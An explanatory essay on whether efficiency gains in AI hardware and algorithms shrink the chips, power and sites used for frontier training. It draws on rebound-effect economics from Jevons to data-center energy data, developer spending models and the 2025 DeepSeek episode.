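# Rebound effects and the physical footprint of frontier AI: do hardware efficiency gains shrink it?

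## What does the physical footprint of frontier AI consist of, and why does its size matter?

The physical footprint of frontier AI is the chips, power capacity, buildings and sites that developers use to train the most capable models of the day. It has become very large. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing behind AI, estimates that the computing equipment at the largest known AI data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, draws 1,246 megawatts (MW). As sites grew to this size, each generation of chips did more computation per watt and per dollar. Whether further efficiency gains would shrink the footprint depends mostly on what developers do with the savings, even if new kinds of hardware made those gains much larger.

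### A training run in numbers

A model like those behind ChatGPT is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In a training run, the developer feeds the model text, compares its predictions with the actual text, and adjusts the parameters to make the predictions slightly more accurate. The run repeats this over trillions of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Nearly all of the work is multiplying and adding numbers with a decimal point. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total number of FLOPs in the run is the training compute.

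A common way to estimate training compute, used in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), is to count six FLOP per token for each active parameter. For Apertus, an open Swiss model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, this gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *Apertus* (2025) estimates 6.74 × 10²⁴. Frontier runs are far bigger. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known one, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

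FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures computing speed. Most developers train on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many operations in parallel. NVIDIA's H100, the usual reference chip, has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s in the 16-bit number format common in training. At 40% of that speed, a single H100 would need about 8,000 years to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers therefore use fast networking to join thousands or tens of thousands of chips into a cluster. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) define a cluster in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* as any amount of compute that works as a single system.

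No cluster runs at its peak speed. Utilization is the share of that speed used for the model's own arithmetic. *MLSYSIM* (2026) attributes some of the shortfall to slow chips that delay others, uneven loads, pauses to save progress, and throttling when chips overheat. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports 558 trillion FLOP/s per H100 on a small cluster, or 56% utilization. Meta reached 38–43% with up to 16,000 H100s, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The Beam team reached 21% on newer B300 chips, or 18% including the warm-up after restarts.

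These figures matter because a chip's rated speed can be a poor guide to its useful speed in training. The B300's rated peak is about 2.3 times the H100's, but at 21% utilization it delivers about 470 trillion useful FLOP/s, compared with 380 to 430 trillion for Meta's H100s. The comparison is rough because the two teams trained different models, but it shows how much of a hardware gain can be lost in practice.

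To compare chips of different types, Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses a common unit, the H100-equivalent. A site's number of H100-equivalents is its total peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic divided by that of one H100.

### From operations to megawatts

Energy efficiency can be measured in FLOP per joule, which is the same as FLOP/s per watt because a watt is one joule per second. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, which gives about 1.4 trillion FLOP per joule at peak for the chip alone. The processors, memory and network switches around it roughly double the power draw, which brings the figure closer to 0.7 trillion.

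The building also uses power for cooling and loses some in conversion. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the facility's total power draw divided by that of its computing equipment. Specialized AI facilities averaged a PUE of 1.14 in 2023, compared with 1.43 for all US data centers, according to figures in Epoch AI's *Estimation*. Multiplying all the overheads together, Epoch AI estimates that a facility at peak draws 2.44 times as much power as its GPUs.

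Put together, these quantities give the identity on which the rest of the analysis relies:

facility power = training compute × PUE / (utilization × peak FLOP per joule × duration)

Peak FLOP per joule here covers all the computing equipment, and utilization must be for the same number format as the peak. An example is a run of 10²⁶ FLOP over ten million seconds (about 116 days) on equipment somewhat better than the H100's.

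| Term | Value in the example | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10²⁶ FLOP | The developer's choice of run size; better algorithms, if the target performance stays fixed |
| PUE | 1.2 | Cooling and power design, climate |
| Utilization | 40% | Software, networking, fewer failures |
| Peak FLOP per joule | 10¹² | Chip and server design, number format |
| Duration | 10⁷ seconds | Management: how long the developer will wait |

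Dividing 1.2 × 10²⁶ by 4 × 10¹⁸ shows that the facility needs 3 × 10⁷ watts, or 30 MW. Because the calculation uses rated peak efficiency, this is the capacity the site must be able to supply. Actual draw is lower. In its estimate for Grok 4, Epoch AI assumes that average draw during training is about three quarters of the peak.

That estimate is a useful comparison with a real run. It puts electricity use at 310 gigawatt-hours, based on 246 million hours of H100 time, which Epoch AI inferred from rather vague public statements by xAI. On about 100,000 H100s, the run would have lasted some 102 days, with a capacity of around 170 MW and an average draw of about 126 MW. The implied utilization is 57% measured against the chip's 16-bit peak but 29% against its 8-bit peak, so a utilization figure means little without its number format.

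Some terms can change much less than others. PUE cannot fall below 1, so perfect cooling would save at most a sixth of the power in the example. Perfect utilization would save 60%. Training runs can last longer, but many already exceed 100 days, and Epoch AI expects growth in their duration to slow because short cycles are an advantage in a fast-moving field. That leaves peak FLOP per joule and training compute as the terms most likely to change by factors of a hundred or a thousand, and increases in them have opposite effects on power.

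The identity has no price term, so cheaper chips change a facility's power only by changing how much training compute a developer buys.

### Chips, power, buildings and sites

The physical footprint of frontier AI consists of chips, power capacity, buildings and the number of sites. These four parts can change independently, although people often describe the footprint as a single quantity, usually in megawatts.

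The number of chips depends on the speed of each chip, while power depends on operations per joule. The example run would take about 25,000 H100s. A chip twice as fast that also drew twice the power would halve that number without changing the total power. Among existing sites, Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which Anthropic uses, has more power for computing than OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas (1,037 MW against 824 MW). Yet Epoch AI estimates that it has less computing capacity, at 818,000 H100-equivalents against 1,019,000. Capacity can also grow faster than power demand at a single site. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) projects that the computing capacity of one Nebraska data center will rise about four and a half times, from 199,000 to 904,000 H100-equivalents, by the third quarter of 2028, while its computing power demand rises by two thirds.

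Denser server racks need less indoor space per megawatt. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an ordinary rack commonly uses about 10 kilowatts, while NVIDIA's rack of 72 GPUs, which is a little over two meters tall, uses over 100 kilowatts. The heat still has to be removed, however, and much of the cooling equipment is outside the building.

A developer can split one training run among several campuses, as Google DeepMind has done. This makes each site smaller than a single site would have been, without necessarily reducing the total footprint.

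A large site also doesn't prove that a developer did a large training run, because the same chips serve users and run experiments. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) shows figures for three companies, where final training runs took less than a quarter of research and development compute. A campus's power capacity sets only an upper limit on the size of the run it can host alone.

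### Two questions that are easy to confuse

If energy efficiency improves tenfold and the other terms of the identity stay the same, a developer who wants the same model as before needs 3 MW instead of 30 MW. A developer who keeps the 30 MW site can use 10²⁷ FLOP to train a better model. Training uses less power only in the first case.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of efficiency gains. The performance effect is that a developer with a given budget can train a better model. The access effect is that developers with smaller budgets can reach a given performance. The paper models performance as a function of money spent on compute. Better hardware or algorithms shift the whole curve, so the same budget yields more performance and the same performance costs less. For example, the cost of training an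 image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test set, fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

Pilz and colleagues illustrate the consequences with three kinds of developer and an unspecified "Capability X". As efficiency improves, a large investor reaches X first, followed by a company with a moderate budget and later by an individual. By then the large investor has developed better capabilities, because it benefits from the same efficiency gains.

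The size of the largest run at a given time is a separate question from how small a run can be and still reach a fixed capability. In the same year, the same chip can make the largest run bigger and allow a smaller run to reach that fixed capability.

The performance effect assumes a constant budget, so it does not by itself make the footprint grow. Epoch AI finds that the cost of AI chips per watt has stayed almost flat, at about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing power once buildings are included. On those figures, a constant budget buys roughly the same amount of power with any generation of chip. The footprint therefore grows only if budgets grow, and they have. Pilz and colleagues cite about $4.6 million for training GPT-3 in 2020 and a reported figure of up to $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023.

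### Why governments care about size

Compute governance regulates AI development through the chips and facilities it needs, and it relies on large training sites being few, costly and visible. Sastry and colleagues point out that data and algorithms are easy to copy, while chips are physical objects that a handful of firms produce and that can be counted, withheld or switched off. Epoch AI identifies large clusters in satellite images by their rows of cooling units, backup generators and electrical substations. Even some large sites are hard to spot, because some standard Amazon buildings hold tens of thousands of chips with no obvious cooling equipment outside. Epoch AI's database covers only about 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a wide margin of error. The method largely fails for small clusters. A cluster of around a thousand H100s draws no more power than many ordinary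 commercial buildings, and *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) finds no power signature that would distinguish it from outside. If dangerous models needed only facilities of that size, inspectors would have to tell them apart from hospitals, hotels and cold stores.

### The rebound argument and the small-facility scenario

The rebound argument is about frontier models, whose training runs have no size fixed by engineering. Performance has improved fairly predictably with more training compute, and a developer in a race gains more from having the best model than from producing last year's model more cheaply. More efficient hardware therefore makes a larger run worth buying. As Ostrovsky summarizes the argument, software and hardware improvements keep cutting the cost and energy of a given level of capability, but much larger models outweigh the savings. If this holds for any efficient hardware, a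 replacement for the GPU would fill the same data centers, and a thousandfold gain in FLOP per joule would turn the 30 MW example into a run of 10²⁹ FLOP at the same power.

The small-facility scenario holds capability fixed instead. A model's potential effects on the world depend on its abilities and hardly at all on its rank among newer models, so if a level of ability is dangerous, it stays dangerous after better models appear. Meanwhile, the resources needed to reach that level keep falling. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that algorithmic progress alone cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Even at the lowest rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of more than 200 over five years. Hardware efficiency gains multiply the savings. The same thousandfold improvement in FLOP per joule would let a developer repeat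 the 10²⁶ FLOP run on 30 kilowatts, the draw of three ordinary server racks.

In the strong form of this scenario, dangerous models are eventually trained on small unmonitored clusters, or even on one consumer GPU. Barnett thinks governance through compute would then probably become infeasible. He presents this as a possible path, gives no date, and notes that most AI computing power is now in relatively few large data centers. The worry is widely shared. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes Sastry and colleagues, who concede that compute becomes "somewhat less governable" each year.

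Both accounts can be true at once, which is partly why people debating them tend to repeat the same arguments. Older capabilities can become achievable in small buildings even if the rebound argument is entirely right and the largest run of any given year still fills a data center. The two sides do disagree about whether frontier developers would keep spending their savings if efficiency rose far faster than it has so far, and about how much protection governments get from watching the large sites while older capabilities spread.

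## When does a more efficient use of a resource raise its total use?

The idea that people respond to efficiency gains by using more of a resource is much older than computing. Economists call the share of the expected saving lost this way the rebound effect. When the rebound exceeds 100%, total use of the resource rises, which is called backfire or the Jevons paradox. Few economists doubt that rebound exists, but they have long disagreed about how large it is and how often it exceeds 100%.

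### Jevons and coal

In *The Coal Question* (1865), the English economist William Stanley Jevons asked how long Britain's cheap coal could last. He thought it "wholly a confusion of ideas" to equate the economical use of fuel with lower consumption, though many people at the time expected better engines and furnaces to make up for the failing supply.

An industry's coal use is the number of works multiplied by the average tonnage each one burns. If blast furnaces need less coal for each ton of iron, profits rise and attract new capital, the price of pig iron falls, and buyers want more of it. Eventually, Jevons argued, the additional furnaces burn more coal than the improvement saved. Where this doesn't happen within one industry, cheaper iron still stimulates other industries that burn coal.

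Jevons didn't apply the argument to household fires, which took about a third of Britain's coal. He accepted that families could burn less by giving up some comfort, and that the coal they saved would stay in the ground for later generations.

Most of Jevons's evidence comes from the steam engine. Engineers measured an engine's "duty", the pounds of water it could raise by one foot on a bushel of coal. In his table, duty rises fourteenfold, from 5.6 million in 1769 to 80 million in 1850. Over those decades, steam power spread from draining mines to most of British industry. His best illustration is Thomas Savery's early engine, which wasted so much heat that hardly anyone could afford to run it. In Jevons's words, "it consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high". Engines burned coal in quantity only after later improvements made steam power worth buying. He expected the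 next improvement to have the same effect on steam ploughs, sewage pumps and steamships, which he thought were close to covering their costs.

In the blast-furnace argument, existing customers buy more of a cheaper product. With Savery's engine, the efficiency gain makes a previously unprofitable use profitable, so demand can jump.

Jevons was wrong about the book's larger question. He treated coal as the only possible source of industrial energy and failed to foresee petroleum and hydroelectric power, as Monthly Review's *Capitalism and the Curse of Energy Efficiency* points out. In 1936, John Maynard Keynes called the argument about coal "over-strained and exaggerated", as quoted in *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question* (2014). Neither criticism applies to the rebound mechanism, which can work whether or not a resource is about to run out.

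### Deriving the direct rebound

People want a resource for the service it provides, such as heat, motion or computation. Efficiency, ε, is the amount of service one unit of the resource provides. If the resource is the only cost of the service, doubling ε halves the service's price.

Let η be the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use of the service rises when its price falls by one percent. With a constant η, use of the service grows as ε^η. Each unit of service now needs only 1/ε as much of the resource, so:

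resource use ∝ ε^η / ε = ε^(η−1)

The exponent is negative when η is below 1, and total use falls. When η is above 1 it is positive, and total use rises. The rebound is the share of the expected saving that fails to appear, which works out as (ε^η − 1)/(ε − 1), where ε is now the factor by which efficiency has improved. For a doubling of efficiency:

| Elasticity η | Use of the service | Use of the resource | Rebound |
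|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | up 23% | down 38% | 23% |
| 1 | doubles | unchanged | 100% |
| 1.5 | up 183% | up 41% | 183% |

Larger efficiency gains make the result much more sensitive to η. After a thousandfold gain, resource use would be half its old level with an elasticity of 0.9 and twice its old level with an elasticity of 1.1. An elasticity of 0.3 would cut it to less than 1% of its old level, and an elasticity of 1.5 would multiply it by about 32. These figures are not forecasts, because demand is unlikely to keep the same elasticity over such a large fall in price, but they show why a small disagreement about demand can lead to opposite predictions about very efficient hardware.

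The formula can also be used to check Jevons's most striking figures. He reported that Scottish ironmasters cut the coal needed for a ton of iron to less than a third of its former amount, and that their total coal use then rose tenfold. Output must therefore have grown more than thirtyfold. If the efficiency gain alone had caused this, the elasticity would have been about 3, or higher if coal was only part of the cost of iron. That seems too high for a basic material. Scottish producers could take sales from rivals elsewhere, and Britain was rapidly building railways and machinery, so the tenfold rise probably combines a rebound with growth that would have happened anyway. Separating the two is difficult in nearly every historical example of backfire.

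The result also depends heavily on the assumption that the resource is the only cost. If fuel makes up a third of the cost of a service, doubling fuel efficiency lowers the service's price by only a sixth. Even with an elasticity of 1.5, which produced a backfire in the table, use of the service then rises by about 31%. Fuel use falls by about 34%, compared with 50% if use of the service had not changed.

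### From one service to the whole economy

The derivation covers only the direct rebound, which is extra use of the service that became cheaper. A driver with a more economical car may drive further. The indirect rebound comes from spending the savings on something else that needs the same resource. The driver might put the money saved on petrol towards a flight. The economy-wide rebound includes both, plus changes in prices and growth. If many drivers buy less petrol, its price falls and other people buy more, while cheaper transport helps the economy grow.

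Energy economists revived Jevons's argument after the oil shocks of the 1970s. In the United States, Daniel Khazzoom objected in 1980 to official forecasts of the savings from efficiency standards for household appliances. The forecasts assumed people would use a more efficient appliance exactly as much as the old one, even though it was cheaper to run. In Britain, Leonard Brookes went further and claimed that efficiency gains across a whole economy raise its energy use, because they allow growth that would otherwise have been too expensive.

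Harry Saunders gave the claim a formal treatment in *The Khazzoom-Brookes Postulate and Neoclassical Growth* (1992). He used standard growth models, in which an economy makes its output from capital, labor and energy. Efficiency gains can raise energy use in these models in two ways: energy becomes cheaper relative to the other inputs, so firms use more of it in their place, and the economy as a whole grows. With a fixed energy price, a common family of such models gives:

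energy use ∝ ε^(σ−1) × output

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily firms can replace one input with another. The exponent has the same form as in the direct rebound, and the threshold is again 1. But the second term adds the growth in output that comes with efficiency, so energy use can rise even when σ is slightly below 1.

In the simplest model, called Cobb-Douglas, σ equals 1. Firms then always spend the same share of output on energy, and energy use rises by the same percentage as output. Backfire is certain in this model, but it can be small. If energy's share is 5% and capital and labor stay the same, doubling energy efficiency raises output and energy use by only about 4%. The result depends on the choice of σ, and a value well below 1 gives a net saving instead. Saunders therefore showed that Brookes's claim was consistent with ordinary growth theory,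 but could not show that it was true of any real economy.

### What the measurements show

Direct rebound has been measured many times, and most estimates are far below 100%. Sorrell, Dimitropoulos and Sommerville (2009), in *Empirical Estimates of the Direct Rebound Effect*, reviewed studies of household energy use in rich countries and concluded that the direct rebound is generally below 30%. Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues (2013), in *The Rebound Effect Is Overplayed*, estimated that changes in behavior erase 5–30% of the expected savings, and that the total loss is no more than 60% once effects on the wider economy are included.

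The figures are low in these markets for two reasons. First, energy is often a modest part of a service's cost, as in the one-third example, since a driver also pays for the car, its insurance and its repairs. Second, people eventually want no more of the service. A family that can already afford to keep its house at 20 degrees will not heat it to 30 just because the boiler has improved, and a commuter with a more economical car still drives the same distance to work.

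The economy-wide figures deserve less confidence. Nobody can observe the same economy without the efficiency gain, so researchers rely on simulations, whose results depend heavily on the elasticities used.

People who invoke the Jevons paradox in debates about AI often overlook this evidence. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released models that matched rival models with far less training compute, and many commentators predicted that demand for AI chips would fall. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, responded by citing the Jevons paradox. Epoch AI agreed that spending on AI compute would probably rise, but called the analogy misleading. Most studies find that energy rebound is too weak to raise total use, and the response to efficiency gains varies by market. For example, more efficient use of water has often led to higher consumption, while better fuel economy in cars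 has mostly lowered costs.

This is a fair objection to treating the paradox as a law, but the household studies mainly cover mature services in countries where nearly everyone already has them. Jevons's strongest cases were industrial uses that were just becoming profitable. A closer precedent for AI would be a technology that went through both stages, from early profitability to near-universal use.

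### Computing since 1945

Computing is the obvious candidate, because no other product has become cheaper so quickly for so long. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, Nordhaus (2007) compiled prices and speeds for more than 200 devices, using a person calculating by hand as one unit of computing power. After inflation, the cost of a computation fell by a factor of about seven trillion from manual calculation in 1850 to the computers of 2006, with almost all of the fall coming after the Second World War. He estimated that the cost halved about every two years from 1945 to 1980 and about every 13 months after that. By comparison, the price of electricity fell 6% a year relative to wages in the half-century after its introduction.

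The resource here is money. If we replace ε with cost efficiency (computation per dollar), the direct rebound formula predicts that total spending on computation rises when η is above 1 and falls when η is below 1.

Nordhaus's figures allow a rough estimate of η. Computing power per hour worked in the United States rose from about one unit in the mid-twentieth century to about a trillion units in 2005. The median cost of a unit fell by a factor of about 190 billion between the machines of the 1940s and those of 2000–2006. Together these give an elasticity of about 1.06. The estimate is crude because it measures installed capacity instead of use and attributes to the price fall all the demand that came from rising incomes and new inventions. Still, it puts computing over the whole period so close to the threshold that modest changes in demand would turn rising spending into falling spending.

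According to Epoch AI, US spending on computers rose from a negligible share of the economy in 1959 to about 1% of GDP by 2000. The share then fell after the dot-com crash, to about 0.6% by the time of the DeepSeek debate, even though computation kept getting cheaper. Extrapolating from the four decades before 2000 would have wrongly predicted a continued rise. One possible explanation for the decline is saturation. A first mobile phone is very useful, but a second adds little because its owner can only use one at a time.

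The share has since risen again. Investment in data centers, computing hardware and networking reached 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7% before the AI boom, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. This series includes buildings and networking equipment, so its level is not strictly comparable with the 1% of 2000. Epoch AI also estimates some of it indirectly, by extending the 2015–2022 trend in computer spending and attributing everything above it to AI. This could count some ordinary business purchases as AI.

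These problems are too small to account for a doubling within a few years. But the doubling does not measure a rebound, because AI gave buyers a new reason to want computation, much as steamships gave them a new reason to want coal, and spending would probably have risen even if chips had not improved. Cheaper computation also helped make today's models affordable, so the effect of price is hard to separate from the effect of the new use, even in principle.

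### Data centers from 2010 to 2018

People who doubt the Jevons argument often cite the electricity use of the world's data centers in the 2010s. The main study is Masanet (2020), *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates*. A co-author's summary, *Our article on changes in data center electricity use* (2020), reports that data centers used 194 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2010 and 205 TWh in 2018, an increase of about 6%, while their workload grew to 6.5 times its 2010 level.

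The workload figure counts compute instances, which are virtual machines running on physical servers. Instances vary in how many operations they perform, so the implied efficiency gain is approximate. On this measure, each unit of electricity supported about six times as much work in 2018 as in 2010. Better servers and cooling contributed, as did companies moving workloads from small server rooms to large cloud facilities. Some of these savings happen only once. Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI*, note that the largest data centers now have a PUE of around 1.1, which leaves little left to save on cooling.

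The flat electricity use does not rule out backfire. Had the workload stayed at its 2010 level, a sixfold efficiency gain would have cut electricity use to about 32 TWh. Actual use was 205 TWh, so extra work used up slightly more than the expected saving. If all of that extra work is counted as rebound, the rebound is about 107%.

That figure is an upper estimate of the response to efficiency, because it attributes all growth in the workload to the efficiency gain. Much of that growth surely had other causes, including more internet users, video streaming and social media. The totals are consistent with a true rebound of either 20% or 90%. They also show that a sector's workload can grow more than sixfold with little extra electricity if efficiency grows almost as fast. Without the efficiency gain, the 2018 workload would have needed about 1,260 TWh.

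The balance did not last. In *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data*, Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre (2026) cite International Energy Agency figures showing that data centers used about 415 TWh of electricity in 2024, twice the 2018 estimate, and that their use grew by about 12% a year from 2017. They attribute the acceleration to cloud computing, online media and social platforms as well as AI. The acceleration began years before chatbots became popular, so AI cannot be the whole explanation.

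Wiesner and colleagues argue that market size and human attention eventually limited the growth of earlier workloads, which allowed efficiency gains to catch up with demand. They expect no such limit for AI models that keep improving with more computation, though it is not yet known whether demand for AI will saturate.

Whether backfire occurs therefore depends on the market and the period. Spending on computing outpaced the economy in some decades and lagged it in others, and computing's electricity use was nearly flat for eight years before doubling in the next six. A single elasticity taken from this history, or from coal or home heating, would be a poor guide to frontier training, where a handful of companies decide how to use cheaper compute.

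## Do AI developers spend efficiency gains on larger training runs?

When chips or training methods become more efficient, a developer can keep the savings, spend them on a better model, or even raise its budget because a better model has become worth paying for. The most profitable choice depends on how quickly a model's value grows with training compute, which is much harder to measure than chip efficiency.

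### The developer's choice

The technical case for spending efficiency gains on larger training runs starts with scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction error falls as training compute grows. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, use a common form in which the error falls smoothly towards a floor that more compute cannot lower. More compute produces a better model, but each further improvement takes more compute than the last. Scaling laws also don't show how much money an improvement is worth.

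Suppose a run with training compute C is worth A·C^a dollars. A reflects the size of the market, and a, between 0 and 1, sets how fast returns diminish. Each unit of compute costs c, counting chips, buildings and electricity, so better cost efficiency means a lower c. Profit is A·C^a − cC, and it is highest where the last unit of compute adds exactly as much value as it costs:

aA·C^(a−1) = c, which gives C = (aA/c)^(1/(1−a))

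Spending, cC, is then proportional to c^(−a/(1−a)), so it rises as c falls. With a = 0.5, halving c quadruples compute and doubles spending. For example, suppose a run costs $1 billion and produces a model worth $2 billion. If c halves, repeating the run yields a profit of $1.5 billion. A run with four times the compute would cost $2 billion and produce a model worth $4 billion, for a profit of $2 billion, which is $500 million more than the developer would make by repeating the original run.

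The price elasticity of demand for compute in this model is 1/(1−a), which is above 1 for every permitted value of a. Anyone who chooses this value function has therefore assumed backfire. If value grows with the logarithm of C instead, each doubling of compute adds the same number of dollars, and the best level of spending doesn't depend on c. If value approaches a ceiling, spending falls as compute gets cheaper.

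| Value of a run | Elasticity | Compute if c halves | Spending if c halves | Spending if c falls a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A·C^0.5 | 2 | × 4 | × 2 | × 1,000 |
| A·C^0.1 | 1.11 | × 2.2 | up 8% | × 2.2 |
| B·log C | 1 | × 2 | unchanged | unchanged |
| Ceiling − B·C^−0.05 | 0.95 | × 1.9 | down 3% | down 28% |
| Ceiling − B·C^−1 | 0.5 | × 1.4 | down 29% | down 97% |

Training compute, measured in FLOP, rises in every row, even for a developer whose models are close to the ceiling and who spends less on the run than before. Growth in training compute therefore does not prove that the physical footprint is growing. The last column also shows that the formula can give implausible results, since the first row would turn a $1 billion run into a $1 trillion one.

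The fourth row has the same shape as a scaling law. If equal reductions in prediction error were worth equal amounts of money, cheaper compute would slightly reduce spending. Backfire requires later reductions to be worth more than earlier ones. Zhang and Zhang make a similar assumption. They accept that the error shows diminishing returns, but give the economic value of a model increasing returns.

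That assumption is plausible for long tasks. If any mistake ruins the whole task, a system that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time, and a customer might pay far more for it. But the same improvement adds little to a task that the model already does well, so the value of a better model probably varies widely between uses.

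Prices give a rough clue to the size of *a*. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models and pay for each token of text a model reads or writes. In their simplest regression, the price per token rises 3.9% with each point on an index that combines eight tests of ability. If a tenfold increase in training compute added ten points, a figure chosen only for illustration, the price would rise by 48% and *a* would be about 0.17. Halving *c* would then raise spending by about 15%. Prices also reflect what a large model costs to run, and revenue depends on how many tokens customers buy, so the true value of *a* could be well above or below 0.17.

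If a is 1 or more, the model sets no limit on the size of the run. Every increase would pay for itself, so the developer would stop only when it ran out of money, chips or power. If money ran out first, the developer would spend its whole budget whatever the price of compute.

### When rivals get the same gain

Developers also have competitors, which the discussion so far has left out. Chip makers sell the same hardware to several developers, and new training methods spread through publications and staff who change jobs. Zhang and Zhang argue that a model's commercial value depends on its ability relative to competing models. Each advance by one company then lowers the value of the others' models, and even the leader has to keep investing to hold its position. They call this the Red Queen effect.

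This gives developers a strong reason to reinvest, but it doesn't necessarily make them spend more. In a simple hypothetical contest, two companies compete for a market worth $40 billion, and each company's share of revenue equals its share of the training compute. The best strategy for each is to spend $10 billion, whatever the price of compute. If the price halves, both companies buy twice as much compute for the same $10 billion and remain level, so the rebound is exactly 100%.

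Total spending in this contest rises only if the market grows or more companies enter. Two more rivals would raise it from $20 billion to $30 billion. Better models may well enlarge the market, and cheaper compute would then raise spending indirectly, but this again depends on how much customers value the improvement.

A rebound of 100% is enough to keep the physical footprint from shrinking. A constant budget would produce that rebound, because the same money has bought roughly the same power capacity with each generation of chip. As long as that relation between cost and power holds, the rebound argument requires a much weaker claim than Jevons made about coal, which was that efficiency increased total consumption.

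### DeepSeek and the spending that followed

After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, investors had to judge whether developers would use efficiency gains for savings or for larger training runs. DeepSeek had built R1 on its earlier model V3, which matched or exceeded Meta's largest Llama 3 model with about a tenth of the training compute, by Epoch AI's estimate. Many investors concluded that developers would need fewer chips, and on 27 January Nvidia's shares fell about 17%, erasing nearly $600 billion of its market value in a day. Satya Nadella, whose company Microsoft was among the largest buyers of Nvidia's chips, cited the Jevons paradox in reply and predicted that use of AI would soar as it became more efficient and accessible.

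Spending rose over the next two years, as Nadella had predicted. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% on a year earlier. That was also 84% of what they spent in all of 2024, which implies a 2024 total of about $250 billion. They expect to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, up from the roughly $640 billion indicated in January. *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) also puts the 2026 total at nearly three times the 2024 level.

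Amazon and Google have told investors to expect another large increase in spending in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars is likely. Nvidia's revenue reached $115.8 billion in its latest quarter, about double that of a year earlier, according to *679 Milliarden Dollar für die KI* on the German stock-market site aktiencheck. Investors who sold Nvidia shares in January 2025 because they expected demand for AI chips to shrink were wrong about at least the next two years.

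These totals are a poor measure of training, however, because they include all of each company's capital spending. Amazon's cloud division, for example, accounted for only $51 billion of Amazon's $79 billion in capital spending in the third quarter. Much of the new equipment will serve customers or run ordinary cloud software. At the companies with published figures, final training runs are a small part even of research computing, so total capital spending could triple without the largest run tripling in size.

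Some of the growth in capital spending is not due to cheaper compute. International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* reports that Meta attributed an increase in its 2026 forecast to higher component prices. Paying more for the same chips and memory raises capital spending without adding hardware. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Microsoft reduced its forecast because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, although its finance chief said demand still exceeded supply. Microsoft's recorded spending therefore understates what it wanted to buy.

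The companies may not be able to keep this up. PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* finds that the same four companies and Oracle together spent $31.8 billion more in their latest quarter than their operations generated.

### Did efficiency cause the growth?

Shortly after Nvidia's shares fell, Epoch AI argued in an essay that algorithmic progress is likely to raise spending on AI compute. The essay is the most careful statement of the rebound argument for AI, partly because it doesn't rely on the Jevons analogy, which Epoch AI considers misleading.

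One part of Epoch AI's argument is the performance effect, which makes very large runs more attractive. The strength of this effect depends on the kind of improvement. DeepSeek's main innovations in V3, which changed the model's internal design, should also help at scales that nobody has yet tried. Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, mostly helps developers reach abilities that existing models already have, so it gives the owner of the largest cluster much less reason to expand.

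The other part is that business customers will shift spending towards AI as it gets cheaper, if it can replace other inputs, especially human labor. Labor income is about 60% of US GDP, while spending on all computing hardware was about 0.6% when Epoch AI wrote the essay. AI that could do any worker's job might therefore raise compute spending a hundredfold relative to the economy. Epoch AI also described the opposite case, in which progress stalls near the chatbots of early 2025. Better algorithms would then mainly make chatbots cheaper, the market would become saturated, and spending on compute would fall.

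Epoch AI reports that over the deep-learning era, the compute language models need to reach a given level of performance has fallen about threefold each year, yet spending on compute has grown more than a thousandfold. Epoch AI says these trends "directly contradict" the idea that algorithmic progress should reduce spending.

The rise in spending contradicts a forecast that spending would fall, but not the weaker claim that it would have risen faster without the efficiency gains. Testing that claim would require knowing what developers would have spent if algorithms had not improved, which the spending record can't show. In the developer's formula with a = 0.5, spending is proportional to A²/c. A threefold rise, like that in the four companies' capital spending since 2024, could therefore come from a threefold fall in the cost of compute, or from a 73% increase in A with no change in cost.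 A could have risen because companies found new uses for AI, because investors became more optimistic, or because ChatGPT showed how large the market was.

Higher spending can also lead to efficiency gains, because a developer with a larger budget can pay for more researchers and experiments. OpenAI reports that software work on its GPT-5.6 models cut the cost of serving them by 20%, and that its ability to find such savings accelerates as the models improve. If so, some of the efficiency gains result from the spending.

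The DeepSeek episode is a weak natural experiment. Although the efficiency gain surprised most outsiders, DeepSeek published its methods, so every developer received them at about the same time and none remained as a comparison. Spending had also already been growing steeply for years.

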